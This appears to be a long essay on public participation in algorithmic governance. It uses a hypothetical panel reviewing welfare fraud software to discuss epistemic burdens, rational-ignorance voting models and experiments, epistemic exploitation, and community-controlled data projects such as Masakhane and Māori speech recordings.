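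This could help explain why Birhane and colleagues found collective exploration so rare. But collective exploration is also slow and expensive, and it takes power away from the organiser, so ignorance may have little to do with its rarity. One test would be to see what an agency does after hiring people who have run such projects before. If it still chooses surveys, money or power is the likelier explanation.

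One reviewer of Scheall's paper raised a more direct objection, that politicians seem eager to take on very difficult tasks such as restructuring a health system. Scheall replied that American health and banking reforms under Obama were easier than what the public had wanted, and that he would class them as public relations. The theory is meant to explain why politicians avoid hard tasks, but when a politician attempts one, Scheall can say that it wasn't the really hard task or that the politician wasn't in earnest. Unless someone fixes a measure of difficulty in advance, no policy could count against the theory.

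### The panel's options

Suppose the town's panel could recommend four changes. A resident would need to know different things to have good reasons for recommending each one.

| Recommendation | What a resident needs to know |
|---|---|
| A clearer notice to people whose claims are flagged | What the present notice says and how it confuses people |
| A changed threshold for flagging claims | That the office can change it, and how many frauds and false flags each setting produces |
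| A redesign of the software | Which data cause the errors, what could replace them and whether the contract allows it |
| Abandonment | What the office would do instead and how well that would work |

The notice is the easiest, especially for a claimant who has received one. A specialist can explain the choice of threshold in one sentence, even though it looks technical: the stricter setting described earlier catches 40 fewer frauds and spares 490 honest people. The main obstacle is finding out that the setting exists. The theory therefore implies that panels will often fail to think of changing the threshold, and that they will think of a redesign but rank it low.

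Residents can avoid part of that burden by delegating. They can ask the office to stop penalising irregular earnings and to report back in six months, knowing only that the problem exists. Redesigning the software themselves would require them to know a great deal about it.

It is harder to say whether the knowledge burden favours abandoning a system, because how much residents need to learn depends on their goals. A resident who believes that no machine should score poor people needs to learn almost nothing before voting to abandon a scoring system, but one who wants as few false accusations as possible needs to know how often caseworkers make them, to compare with the system.

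The same goes for keeping the software. Schliesser quotes Scheall's remark that a "do-nothing policy" bears no epistemic burden because it aims at no particular end. The choice is easy for a resident who votes for the present system with no particular aim, but a resident who votes for it because she thinks it protects honest claimants needs that record as much as her opponent does.

Scheall expects people to choose simple policies over ambitious ones, but a simple recommendation can have large consequences. A panel can propose abandoning the software in one sentence, and doing so would change how the office handles every claim. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect that panels will choose between a better notice and a plain yes or no on the software, and neglect options in the middle, such as a new threshold or a redesign. It doesn't imply that they will prefer small changes in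 general.

Amsterdam's Participation Council ultimately said no, but its members had also found specific technical faults. There is little sign that they gave a simple answer because they lacked alternatives they could understand.

### Criticism of the theory

Scott Scheall expanded the policymaker argument in his book *F. A. Hayek and the Epistemology of Politics*. In 2021, the journal *Cosmos + Taxis* published a symposium issue on the book, in which several scholars discussed the argument and Scheall responded.

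Koppl (2021), in *Scheall on the Epistemic Limits of Policy*, suspects that Scheall's central claim is empty. Scheall defines "deliberately can" as "knows enough to", but he counts practical ability as knowledge, so "knows enough to" seems to mean "is able to". The theory would then amount to saying that politicians can't do what they can't do. This objection weakens the argument about "can" more than the claim that missing knowledge narrows the options people consider. The second is a factual claim, and it would be false if people didn't overlook options they could learn about.

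Koppl also observes that people sometimes think longest about what they understand least. Some lottery players agonise over their numbers because they know they have no basis for choosing them. He grants that Scheall is concerned with acting on purpose, not thinking hard. Still, a panel could spend a whole day on the redesign because it is baffling, and an organiser who measured interest by time would mistake the panel's confusion for interest.

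Dekker (2021), in *The Political Process*, complains that Scheall mostly treats ignorance as either present or absent, which leaves little room for learning. Ranking options by difficulty partly answers this, since it allows for degrees. Dekker's other points are harder to answer. One is that everyone acts despite ignorance, including business leaders and people running a household, and that the main effects of many everyday policies are well known. A clearer notice is surely one such policy. Another point is that people discover what they want while they argue about it, so a resident may arrive with no goal definite enough to have a knowledge burden.

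Schliesser likewise thinks Scheall neglects trial and error. An office that tried the stricter threshold for three months would learn things it could not have learned from a briefing. Schliesser adds that aiming too high can be worthwhile, citing the European countries that set out to form an "ever-closer union". They may never achieve it, but the attempt probably helped keep peace between France and Germany.

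The AIDS activists described earlier illustrate both points. Changing how scientists tested drugs must have looked extremely hard to Mark Harrington, a film graduate, in the 1980s. He took it on because lives depended on it, and activists usually began with a single trial. Scheall holds that incentives can't lighten a burden, and wanting a cure indeed didn't teach anyone immunology. But a strong enough motive can make people consider a task that looks impossibly hard and start on the part they can manage. That is hard to reconcile with a filter that operates before motives come into play.

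### What the experiments tested

*Ignorance and Moral Judgment* is the theory's main experimental test, and both of the theory's originators helped write it. The experiment used the trolley problem, in which a runaway train will kill five workers unless someone presses a button to send it down a track where it will kill one. When they knew all of this, 151 of the 176 participants in the analysis pressed the button.

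In some versions, the researchers then withheld the number of people on one or both tracks, and in others participants could solve a puzzle to find out. One version had a broken button that participants could repair only by solving a logic puzzle. People leaned towards the option with less to learn. They were more likely to do nothing when they lacked information about the result of pressing the button, and more likely to press it when they lacked information about the result of doing nothing.

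This supports the claim that people value options less when they are hard to learn about. It doesn't test whether difficulty stops people from considering options at all, because the researchers told everyone what the options were. Participants also had only 90 seconds for versions with a puzzle, and the researchers recorded anyone who ran out of time as having done nothing. Some of the apparent preference for doing nothing may therefore have been slow reading.

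The researchers also wrote that they had no reason to expect ignorance to shift judgements in any particular direction, so a shift either way would have counted in the theory's favour. In a second experiment, with 178 people, they compared ignorance with the reluctance to push someone to their death by hand. Each reduced the number of people willing to sacrifice one worker, and the two effects were independent. The theory claims that ignorance comes before this reluctance, but the researchers conceded that they could not conclude that from the results.

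A panel could provide a better test. The organiser could teach half the residents how such software turns scores into flags, without mentioning any recommendations, and teach the other half something else. Everyone would then list every recommendation they could think of. If the first half proposed a new threshold no more often than the second, that would count against the idea that missing knowledge filters the options people consider.

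### When people misjudge what they know

People can only filter options by how hard they seem, but Scheall's definition concerns how much a person actually has to learn, and the two can differ widely. He acknowledges that people judge their own ignorance imperfectly, and distinguishes first-order ignorance, a lack of knowledge, from second-order ignorance, not knowing whether one has that knowledge.

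People who know enough to do something but doubt their knowledge will avoid trying, whereas those unaware of their ignorance will attempt things they can't do. Scheall thinks such unwarranted doubt is rare among policymakers, though he gives no figures. It may well be more common among residents who have always heard that software is a matter for experts.

Both mistakes could occur on the town's panel. A resident who assumes that flagged people are probably guilty might find it easy to vote to keep the software and see nothing more to learn. A claimant with a good idea for rewriting the notice might keep quiet because she thinks she would have to understand the statistics first.

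A good briefing would affect these two people in opposite ways. She would learn that she already knows enough, while he would learn that most flags are wrong and that he needs to ask about the caseworkers before he can decide. He would then have less to learn than he had that morning, but the decision would feel harder. An organiser who asked him only how confident he felt might conclude that the briefing had failed.

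## When studying the question costs a participant more than it returns

A resident who knows exactly what she would have to learn about the fraud software may still decide not to learn it. She has a job, the briefing pack is long, and she has one vote out of 25. Economists call it rational ignorance when people don't study a question because their influence on the outcome is too small to justify the effort. Unlike the filter that Scheall and Crutchfield describe, rational ignorance is a deliberate choice, and with a few assumptions one can calculate when it makes sense.

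### Downs's argument

The idea comes from Anthony Downs's book on elections, *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). A citizen benefits from other voters being well informed whether or not he has read anything himself, and if they are badly informed, his own reading can't change the result. So he doesn't study the issues, everyone else does the same, and "the election does not reflect the true consent of the governed".

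Martinelli (2003), in *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?*, accepts this argument's claim that individual voters learn very little, but not that the group must therefore do no better than a coin toss. He shows that a large group can sometimes decide well even though each member knows hardly anything.

### What studying is worth to one voter

Suppose that one of the panel's two options is better for everyone, and that beforehand each option is equally likely to be the better one. All 25 residents vote without discussing it, and the majority wins. A resident's vote changes the result only if the other 24 split 12 to 12, which makes her pivotal. In that case she picks the better option half the time if she hasn't studied, and with probability x if she has. Studying therefore raises the chance of a right decision by x − 1/2, multiplied by the probability p that she is pivotal.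 Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2017), in *Voting with endogenous information acquisition*, put the resulting condition this way. Learning pays if

(x − 1/2)p ≥ c/M

where c is what the learning costs her and M is what a right decision is worth to her.

If she needs 20 hours to understand the software and values her time at $15 an hour, c is $300. If studying makes her right 80% of the time, M must then be at least $1,000 divided by p.

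The value of p depends on the size of the group and on what the others know. If the group has N members and each of the others votes for the better option with probability z, then p is the number of ways to choose half of the other N − 1 members, multiplied by z(1 − z) raised to the power (N − 1)/2. If the group has three members and the other two guess, p is 2 × 1/4, or one half.

| Group size | The other members | Chance that her vote decides | Gain needed to justify studying |
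|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Nobody has studied | 50% | $2,000 |
| 25 | Nobody has studied | 16% | about $6,200 |
| 1,001 | Nobody has studied | 2.5% | about $39,600 |
| 25 | Everyone has studied | 0.08% | about $1.3 million |

Group size matters far less than what the other members know. A group of 1,001 is 40 times as large as the panel, but the gain she needs is only about six times as large, because the chance of a tie falls with the square root of the number of voters. If the other 24 panel members are each right 80% of the time, however, they will split evenly only about once in 1,300 votes, so her own study will almost certainly not change the result.

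This gives everyone a reason to leave the studying to someone else. If a right decision is worth $10,000 to each resident, the benefit of studying exceeds its cost for a resident when nobody else has studied, but not when everybody else has. In equilibrium, each resident studies with a probability of about one third. About eight people then study, the others guess, and the majority is right about 84% of the time. If all 25 studied, they would spend about $5,000 more in total and the majority would almost always be right, an improvement worth another $39,000 to the panel. But each resident would pay the full cost of studying and receive only a twenty-fifth of the benefit.

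The effort required and a low chance of casting the deciding vote both discourage study, but only the effort comes from the difficulty of the subject. If a resident could learn everything without effort, she would vote for the better option however little her vote mattered. So if she guesses because studying takes too much effort, her vote is distorted in the sense defined earlier. If she stays home because one vote in 25 seems pointless, her reason isn't distorted, since full knowledge wouldn't change her mind.

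### How a large group can be right when its members know little

So far, a resident either studies for 20 hours or doesn't study. Martinelli lets each voter choose how much to learn. In his model, being right with probability 1/2 + x takes effort C(x). In one example, C(x) = x^γ, where the exponent γ (gamma) is greater than 1 and sets how much less effort it takes to learn a little than a lot. Dividing x by 10 divides the effort by 100 if γ is 2, and by 1,000 if γ is 3.

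As the group grows, each member learns less and less. The chance that the majority is right nevertheless approaches one of three values:

- If γ is below 2, it approaches 1/2, as Downs feared.
- If γ is exactly 2, it approaches about 0.74, when a right decision is worth 1 to each voter and almost nobody has a fixed preference.
- If γ is above 2, it approaches 1.

With n voters, the better option's expected lead is proportional to n times x, each voter's accuracy above chance, while luck typically shifts the count by about the square root of n. Each voter studies until the effort of gaining a little more accuracy equals the benefit, which shrinks as a tie becomes less likely. When γ is 2, x falls in proportion to one over the square root of n, so the lead and the shift from luck grow at the same rate. When γ is higher, x falls more slowly, so the lead eventually far exceeds the shift from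 luck.

In Martinelli's figures, when γ is 3, each of 101 voters is right 58% of the time and the majority is wrong 4.7% of the time. With 1,001 voters, each is right only 53% of the time, but the majority is wrong 2% of the time. When γ is 2, the majority is wrong about 26% of the time with either number of voters. That is worse than any one of those voters would do alone, because a person deciding alone would find it worthwhile to learn the whole truth.

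In the general theorem, the majority becomes certain to be right as the group grows only if the effort needed for a further bit of accuracy starts at zero and at first hardly rises. If even the first bit takes a definite amount of effort, nobody learns anything once the group is large enough, because the benefit of that first bit keeps shrinking while the effort stays the same.

On technical subjects, people often have to study for some time before they can do better than guess. Suppose that a resident needs three hours, or $45 of her time, to reach that point, and that a right decision is worth $1,000 to her. Even if those three hours taught her everything, they would be worth only half of p times $1,000. This is about $80 on the panel of 25, and less than $45 in any group of more than about 80 people, where nobody would start studying. In Martinelli's model, learning never makes voters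 less accurate, but in practice a little learning can. Someone who learns only that the software catches 80% of fraud may conclude that most flagged claimants are guilty.

His result does allow for information that people pick up without effort. If everyone gains a little accuracy this way, a large enough electorate will get the answer right, but a panel is too small to benefit much. If each person is right 55% of the time, the majority in a group of 1,001 is right 99.9% of the time, and the majority in a panel of 25 only 69%.

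Martinelli's main model also assumes that neither option looks better beforehand. Heese, in *On Political Information and Culture*, drops that assumption and finds that even when learning a little takes extremely little effort, a large electorate can settle into either of two stable patterns. In one, people learn enough for the majority to be right. In the other, they learn so little that the option they favoured at the start wins regardless of which option is better. Heese gives an example of both patterns with only 21 voters.

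The town's panel could easily fall into this trap. If most residents assume that the office bought sensible software, those who don't study will vote to keep it, and a vote against it will rarely change the result. But if the software is bad and a few neighbours start to study, their votes bring the count closer to a tie, which makes studying more worthwhile for her too. Other people's learning, which made hers pointless in the earlier calculation, now encourages it. Heese suggests that this may be one reason campaigns to inform voters often have little effect, since they make learning easier for each person without changing what people expect of one another.

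### What people do in the laboratory

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the condition on 368 students in Pittsburgh. In each of 25 rounds, a computer assigned every group a red or blue jar without showing them which. Each member could pay to see the colour of one ball from the jar. Then everyone had to vote on the jar's colour, and each member received a dollar if the majority was right. In some sessions the ball matched the jar 70% of the time, and in others it always did.

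| Accuracy of the ball | Group size | Price | Share who should buy | Share who bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 5 cents | 100% | 69.5% |
| 70% | 3 | 8 cents | 100% | 58.2% |
| 70% | 3 | 25 cents | 0% | 27.2% |
| 70% | 7 | 5 cents | 66.9% | 76.7% |
| 70% | 7 | 8 cents | 0% | 51.4% |
| 70% | 13 | 8 cents | 0% | 46.3% |
| 100% | 3 | 8 cents | 82.5% | 81.5% |
| 100% | 7 | 8 cents | 44.7% | 55.6% |

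In the groups of 13, looking at a ball cost 8 cents and was worth at most about 4.5 cents to the buyer, yet members paid to look in 46% of cases. At that price, majority decisions were right 76% of the time in groups of 13 and 64.5% of the time in groups of three, although in theory the larger groups should have done no better than chance.

Public spirit does not explain all of this. When the right choice is never to buy, any error looks like excess learning, just as any error looks like laziness when the right choice is always to buy. In the 25-cent sessions, a ball was worth at most 20 cents even to someone deciding alone, yet people bought one 27% of the time, which gives some idea of how common errors were.

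When the information was perfect, people behaved much more as the theory predicts, and bought it less often in groups of seven than in groups of three. Perhaps people see more easily that their own effort is unnecessary when a single informed colleague knows the answer for certain. Bhattacharya and colleagues considered whether people facing unreliable information ignored the rest of the group, which would explain why they bought too much in large groups but not why they bought too little in groups of three. A model in which people make random mistakes and dislike risk fitted the results best.

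Residents who study fraud software end up with unreliable knowledge, so the sessions with 70% accuracy are the closer comparison. But participants in the experiment "learned" by paying a few cents and clicking on a ball. They didn't have to read anything difficult or find out what a false positive is. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to the price of knowledge, but little about how they respond to its difficulty.

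A similar experiment in Mexico City had a less encouraging result. In *Ignorance and bias in collective decisions*, Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues (2017) formed groups of three or seven students, offered each member information at a random price, and allowed people to abstain. Under majority rule, members bought information only 33% of the time, about half the rate the theory implied for groups of three. Group size did not affect how often they bought it, although the theory implied a large effect.

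People who hadn't bought information should have abstained to avoid cancelling out the votes of those who had. But in groups of three, 76% of them voted, as did 61% in groups of seven. Elbittar and colleagues classed about 40% of their subjects as biased, meaning that they seemed to trust their hunches about a coin toss. Those hunches were right about half the time. Majorities were right in 60% to 63% of rounds, whereas one person who looked at one ball would have been right 67% of the time.

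Guesses by uninformed voters can do serious damage in a large group. In the model from *Ignorance and Naivete in Large Elections* (Martinelli, 2011), voters may abstain, and becoming informed always takes some effort. If everyone is rational, most people abstain, a small informed fraction votes, and the group chooses correctly. If some people vote without knowing anything, a tie no longer gives much evidence about which option is right. Rational but uninformed voters then stop abstaining and vote for the option they initially favoured, and the group fails to choose correctly.

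The two experiments had different results on whether people learn too much or too little, perhaps partly because their rules on abstaining differed. In both, people took less account of the size of their group than careful calculation would warrant. This fits an earlier finding, cited by Bhattacharya and colleagues, that people in voting experiments greatly overestimate how often their vote decides the outcome, although less so with experience. First-time panel members might therefore study more than the condition implies because they overrate their own influence.

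### People who asked for the vote

*Voter Motivation and the Quality of Democratic Choice* (Mechtenberg and Tyran, 2018) describes an experiment in which 168 students in Vienna, in groups of seven, acted as citizens choosing which of two companies should carry out a building project. A right choice paid each member €25 if the computer drew that round for payment. Members could buy a hint that was right 60% of the time, for €0.10, €0.90 or €1.70. Instead of being put to a vote, the choice could be left to a simulated mayor, who was right either 60% or 90% of the time.

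In half the groups, members could petition for a vote, and four signatures were enough. The researchers gave the other groups the same sequence of votes and mayoral decisions without asking them. When groups had petitioned for the vote, 79% of members bought the hint, compared with 65% when the researchers had imposed it. In theory, between 38% and 50% should have bought it.

The gap can't be due to keener people choosing to vote, because every group that could petition did so under the poor mayor and none did under the good one. The gap was also larger than the effect of a price cut. In groups with an imposed vote, cutting the price from €1.70 to €0.90 raised the share of buyers from 55% to 65%. Petitioning raised it from 55% to 71% with the price still at €1.70.

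Mechtenberg and Tyran attribute this to members' expectations of each other. A successful petition made members more confident that the others would learn, and those who like to return cooperation then learned too. In the earlier calculation, the same confidence would have been a reason not to learn. The students may also have been acting as they thought good citizens should, since their instructions were about citizens and a mayor. Still, the result suggests that the town's panel members may be less willing to study the question, because the benefits office chose it and none of them had asked to vote on it.

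Members may also need to see that their colleagues are making an effort. Seebauer and Großer (2017), in *Standing versus Ad Hoc Committees with Costly Information Acquisition*, found that small committees did poorly on average when information cost money, and that standing committees did even worse than newly formed ones. The researchers attribute this to the limited feedback members had about how much their colleagues were learning.

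### When the panel talks before it votes

Real panels spend most of their time talking, but the condition assumes that members don't talk before they vote. When they do, one person who has studied can sway everyone else's vote as well as casting her own. If the other 24 residents haven't studied and will follow her advice, p is 1. A right decision then has to be worth only $1,000 to her to justify studying, compared with $6,200 in a silent vote.

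Domènech-Gironell, Lorecchio and Tejada (2024), in *Information Acquisition in Deliberative Democracies*, added discussion to Martinelli's model and found that it can raise or lower the accuracy of decisions. Discussion gives members another reason to rely on each other's reading, but it also gives someone a reason to become the group's expert.

The panel's figures can illustrate both. The table assumes that everyone wants the same thing and that residents who have studied the question honestly report what they found.

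| Worth of a right decision to each resident | Silent vote | Vote after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | Nobody studies, and the panel is right 50% of the time | One resident studies, and the panel is right 80% of the time |
| $10,000 | About a third study, and the panel is right 84% of the time | One, three or five study, and the panel is right 80%, 90% or 94% of the time |

Discussion greatly helps the panel when a right decision is worth $3,000, but it can make things slightly worse when a right decision is worth $10,000, because the panel may end up relying on a single expert. A second resident would then gain nothing by studying. If she agreed with the expert, the panel's decision wouldn't change, and if she disagreed, the panel couldn't tell which of them was right. Two more people would both have to study to improve on one expert, so neither has a reason to study alone.

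Domènech-Gironell and colleagues warn in particular against encouraging deliberation without also making information easier to get. Their model also assumes that members believe each other, but the AIDS activists who learned the science found that members may not.

Panels that seek consensus instead of counting votes may need a further adjustment. When Elbittar and colleagues required unanimity to overturn a default option, the share of members who bought information fell from 33% to 27%. But members could not talk to each other in that experiment. In a separate experiment, Puca, Saral and Sepe found little difference between voting rules when members could communicate freely (*The Value of Consensus*).

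### What a right decision is worth

Few residents stand to gain $6,200 from a better decision about fraud software. A taxpayer with no claim of her own might save a few dollars a year. If M included only each person's own financial gain, hardly anyone on the panel would study at home.

But M can include what happens to other people. The stricter setting described earlier would spare 490 honest claimants a false flag. If each false flag costs the claimant $500, the total is $245,000. A resident who valued a stranger's dollar at two and a half cents of her own would count that as just over $6,100, almost enough to justify 20 hours of reading. On a small panel, a mild concern for others can therefore be enough to make studying worthwhile when few colleagues have studied, but almost no amount of concern is enough when all of them have.

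Some panel members also have more at stake than others. *Voter Attention and Distributive Politics* (Heese, 2020) studies elections in which voters want different things and those with more to gain learn more. In a simple case, a majority would gain a little from one option and a minority would gain a lot from the other. If learning takes more effort than the majority's small gain justifies, only the minority learns. The majority's guesses cancel out, and the minority gets its way. Uninformed voters in this model have almost no power, even though all votes count equally.

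On the town's panel this would favour claimants, who could lose their rent, over taxpayers, who could lose very little, but two things could weaken that advantage. Uninformed votes cancel out only if they are as likely to go one way as the other, and residents who assume that flagged people are guilty will all err in the same direction. Claimants may also need more hours to study the question, and a larger stake makes up for this only if it grows at least as fast as the hours do. Someone who needs 40 hours instead of 20, because she left school early or reads the pack in her second language, needs a gain of $12,400 to justify the effort.

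The condition assumes that the majority's choice takes effect, but the panel only advises the office. If the office follows such advice one time in four, a right recommendation is worth a quarter as much, and the gain a resident needs rises from $6,200 to about $24,800. Pandey and Saxena's cases suggest that such a rate is plausible. A resident who expects the office to ignore the panel has no reason to study to influence the decision, however short the briefing pack is.

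A participant may still have other reasons to study the question. Unlike a taxpayer with no claim, a claimant who learns how the software treats irregular earnings can use that knowledge to appeal a decision in her own case, however the panel votes.

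## What communities are asked to explain, and who benefits

A claimant on the town's panel has to teach as well as learn. The officials have probably never gone three weeks without money, and the data scientist doesn't know about the shared letterbox. Someone who has lived with these problems has to explain them, perhaps several times, and may have to produce bank statements before anyone believes her. A briefing pack can't relieve her of this epistemic labour, because she already knows what she is explaining.

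### Exploitation and disbelief

In *Epistemic Exploitation*, Berenstain (2016) describes what happens when privileged people compel marginalised people to explain the oppression they face. The work is usually unpaid, few people recognise it as work, and it uses up time and emotional strength the person needed for something else. Berenstain quotes Brittney Cooper, a Rutgers professor who refused to explain yet again to white feminists how the pay gap affects black women. Some of Cooper's colleagues call such work a tax.

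Berenstain considers it coercive because refusing can also harm the person asked. In her example, a white woman touches the hair of Amina, a black woman, who tells her to stop. A white acquaintance then asks Amina why she was so rude. She is too tired to explain the history behind her reaction, but if she declines, he may think of her as angry and oversensitive. A benefit claimant could face a similar choice. If she won't describe how she lived while her payments were stopped, the officials who pay her rent may wonder what she is hiding.

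Explaining takes more work when listeners don't believe the speaker. When a listener presents his doubt as a serious objection, a speaker who doesn't answer seems to have lost the argument, but he can also doubt any answer she gives.

Berenstain calls the exchange exploitative even if the listener learns something and acts on it, because the speaker has still lost the time and the listener often gets the praise. But she allows that people can freely choose to teach others about their lives, so an invitation to speak to the panel needn't be exploitative if a claimant can decline without suffering for it. Neal (2018), in *Epistemic Entrapment*, agrees that some ways of asking are wrong but objects that Berenstain's account creates more barriers. An official too afraid of exploiting claimants might stop asking them anything and never hear about the letterbox.

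Berenstain connects exploitation with two other wrongs that the philosopher Miranda Fricker identified. One is testimonial injustice, in which a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice (Fricker, 2007). An official would commit this injustice if he discounted a claimant's story because he assumed people on benefits lie.

Hermeneutical injustice arises when a society lacks the concepts that a marginalised group needs to make sense of its experience. Fürst recounts Fricker's main example, Carmita Wood, who suffered sexual harassment before that concept existed. When Wood left her job and applied for unemployment benefit, the form had no suitable box, so she gave "personal reasons". Similarly, a shift worker might sense that a program's scores disadvantage people like her but be able to say only that the system is unfair, because she lacks the idea that one variable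 can stand in for another.

Fricker (2017), in *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice*, insists that neither of these wrongs is deliberate, so a listener who understands but pretends not to is committing neither. She also accepts David Coady's suggestion that people can suffer a distributive injustice when they get less than their fair share of education or expert advice. This comes closest to describing the situation of a claimant who has to learn about error rates without help.

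### The Los Angeles project

Pierre and colleagues used these ideas to criticise their own research. In 2014, after a police officer killed Michael Brown, journalists reported that the United States had no trusted official count of people killed by police. Four of the five researchers began examining the official figures for Los Angeles County. They found that no law compelled police departments to report killings and that details about victims often differed between datasets. In 2015, the newest figures in one FBI report were from 2012.

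The researchers then invited the public to the university to help interpret the data. More than 50 people came, including residents, students and grassroots organisers. Local groups were already doing their own research. Organisers had gone door to door in neighbourhoods where police violence had occurred and written down what people told them. Two of the groups wanted to abolish the institutions responsible for the violence. They had no interest in better police statistics because, in their experience, data projects meant to reform those institutions only entrenched them.

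The researchers kept their attention on the official data. They published articles, won grants and improved their job prospects, and all but one eventually left the university and the city.

A later project included a March 2020 interview with an organiser at a youth organisation that had taken part in the earlier work. The organisation, led by families of people killed by police, had successfully lobbied California to open reports of such killings to public records requests. Its volunteers copied the reports into a database and took care to keep the victims' names attached. Academics and journalists often used the database without crediting the organisation or naming the dead. The organiser complained that academics had won grants for this kind of work and wiped away what families had done for years "because it affected them directly".

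Pierre and colleagues derive three burdens from these two projects. Community members educate researchers with energy they could have spent on their own campaigns. Their listeners discount what they say or regard them as angry and unreasonable. Researchers receive the resulting recognition and money. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) lists the taking of a community's knowledge separately, as epistemic appropriation.

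The evidence is strongest for the loss of credit, because the organiser raised it herself and the researchers confirm that they gained grants and publications. It is weaker for diverted energy, because nobody counted the hours or asked the people at the event whether they regretted coming. Some may have been glad to come, since the local groups wanted the public to listen to them.

The claim about discounted testimony is the weakest. Pierre and colleagues say they were neglectful rather than openly hostile. But someone can believe every account of police violence and still disagree about abolishing the police. Testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense requires a prejudiced judgement of credibility, which this case doesn't clearly involve.

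All of this evidence comes from two of the researchers' own projects, neither of which was about an AI system, and the evidence from one is a single interview. The researchers deserve some trust for criticising themselves in print, but readers hear from the community almost entirely through them. Pierre and colleagues say their cases are a small share of the possible examples, and admit that they never explicitly asked the groups what help would have been useful.

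Their use of "hermeneutical injustice" departs from Fricker's. They apply it in one place to demands that oppressed people supply "objective" evidence, and in another to demands that oppressed people educate the privileged. The second use is much closer to Berenstain's concept of exploitation. The Los Angeles groups had no trouble describing what was happening to them, but others didn't take up their ideas. Berenstain, following the philosopher Kristie Dotson, calls this contributory injustice. The distinction matters in practice because a group that already has the concepts it needs is waiting for officials to use them, and extra time to develop concepts won't help.

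Birhane and colleagues cite this study to support their claim that everyone in a participatory process has to gather information, but it doesn't really do so, since the organisers knew their subject better than the researchers did. It suggests instead that when people who need to learn leave the work to those who already know, their epistemic burden can become the other group's epistemic labour.

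This labour may put people off, but it doesn't distort their incentives in the sense defined earlier. An organiser who declines an invitation because her last project earned someone else a grant would have the same reason to decline even if she knew everything about the software. The youth organisation's organiser was deeply ambivalent about help from computer scientists, but still interested in it.

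### What agencies write down

Even when people explain themselves, an agency may record only part of what they say. Pandey and Saxena looked for this in eight documents about Allegheny County and seven each about Detroit and Oakland, dating from 2014 to 2024. Most were official, but each case included one from a community group for comparison. They noted whose voice appeared in each document and where, how the document described the public's contribution and the agency's reasons, and which known objections it left out.

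They found a pattern they call the legibility trap. An agency can account only for what it has documented, and it chooses its categories before anyone speaks. The number of meetings and worries about data security fit those categories easily, but a demand not to use the system at all usually doesn't. The benefits office could make the same mistake with a feedback form that asked only how to improve the software, because a claimant who thought no machine should score poor people would have nowhere to say so.

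Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a tool to score families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its hotline. The county's FAQ describes community engagement as a priority and mentions six meetings. The stakeholders listed in an evaluation include agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Families whose data the tool uses don't appear as participants in any of the documents. In separate research, affected families objected to the tool treating poverty as a sign of risk, but the official documents don't record anyone considering or rejecting that objection.

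This can happen even if no official is prejudiced. Fricker discusses the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's example of a court that keeps using an old list of expert witnesses. Because nobody has updated the list, the same white men testify repeatedly and other qualified people never get to speak. An agency's usual list of stakeholders could easily have the same effect.

Detroit's police began using facial recognition under a contract they signed in 2017 without public input or council approval. In September 2020, the activist Tawana Petty told the city council that the technology was racially biased, and that the city was using it on black residents while mainly white cities were banning it. A councilman who supported the contract said that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated Petty's criticism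 of racial surveillance as one more preference that others could outweigh.

That reading is open to dispute. Their source for the hearing is a report by a local radio station, WDET, which can't establish what the council's minutes kept or left out. They also list opposition to the contract among the things the record preserved. The council seems to have heard the demand to stop and voted against that demand. This differs from Allegheny's failure and may not be a failure at all.

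In 2021, Detroit passed an ordinance requiring a public hearing and a council vote before the city adopts new surveillance technology. But it let the police bypass council approval in "exigent circumstances" and left them to decide what counted as exigent.

Oakland went further. After residents organised against a surveillance centre at the port, the city created a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016. Under a separate ordinance, the council must approve any new surveillance technology, and it has to consider the commission's recommendation and find that the benefits outweigh the costs before it does so. Pandey and Saxena identify four features that set Oakland apart:

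- The law allowed the city to refuse a technology before any particular consultation began.
- A body outside the police department reviewed proposals.
- The city had to justify the technology, so residents did not have to prove that it was harmful.
- The police had to report on its use every year.

The commission consists of nine volunteers with no full-time staff. It still only advises, and the council has the power to refuse. Oakland's residents had gained a legal right to answers but still had to work to get them. A 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had broken the ordinance by failing to provide documents that the commission requested.

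Documents are good evidence of what an agency was willing to say officially. Officials may sincerely remember listening to residents and say so in an interview, but a report shows whether the agency wrote down anything residents said. Documents can't show what people said in an unrecorded meeting, whether an official considered an objection and rejected it without writing that down, or whether the agency would have acted differently with a fuller record. Pandey and Saxena resolved their coding disagreements through discussion and give no statistics on how often they agreed.

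They also chose three American cases to illustrate different outcomes, so the cases are not evidence of how common the pattern is. Oakland differs from the other two places in many ways besides its ordinance, including its history of organised resistance and its supply of legal expertise. The four features are plausible explanations for its better record, but no comparison has yet separated their effects.

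Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot offers some support for the general idea. The Participation Council had clearly stated both a technical objection to using age and its advice to stop. The city dropped age but went ahead with the pilot.

### When the community keeps control

Masakhane (the African translation network described earlier) and the Māori recording project both required a great deal from participants. They differed from the Los Angeles case in who set the purpose of the work and who decided what happened to the results.

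*Masakhane* (2020) traces the network of the same name to the 2019 Deep Learning Indaba, a meeting of African AI researchers. The network's members came from more than 20 countries, published their meeting agendas and voted on them. The founding paper shares credit more widely than most academic papers do, listing its contributors in random order after the symbol ∀ ("for all" in logic), which stands for the whole community.

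Birhane and colleagues also warn that openness could let companies with more data and computing power use the network's work to improve their products without supporting the people who produced it, and that these companies might then come to be seen as the authorities on African languages. They don't document a case of this. The community was never fully separate from companies. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020) lists contributors from universities, South Africa's parliament and company laboratories, including Google Research.

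The Māori community had 300 hours of recordings, enough to build speech recognition and grammar tools, which made the recordings valuable to outsiders. The community had to act explicitly to keep companies from getting the data, at a time when Western open-data initiatives encouraged sharing. It established protocols for Māori data and required that any technology built from the recordings be developed by Māori developers and directly benefit Māori people.

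Keeping the recordings doesn't remove the commercial risk entirely, because a company could still collect Māori speech elsewhere and build a rival tool. The community also has to find the money and technical skill to build its own tool, while Masakhane's members can draw on anyone who wants to help.

Both projects had an advantage that benefit claimants lack. Nobody doubts a Māori speaker's ability to speak Māori, but a claimant who describes how being wrongly flagged harmed her may have to convince the office that flagged her. She also can't withhold her data, because the office already has it, though she can withhold her account of what the data mean.

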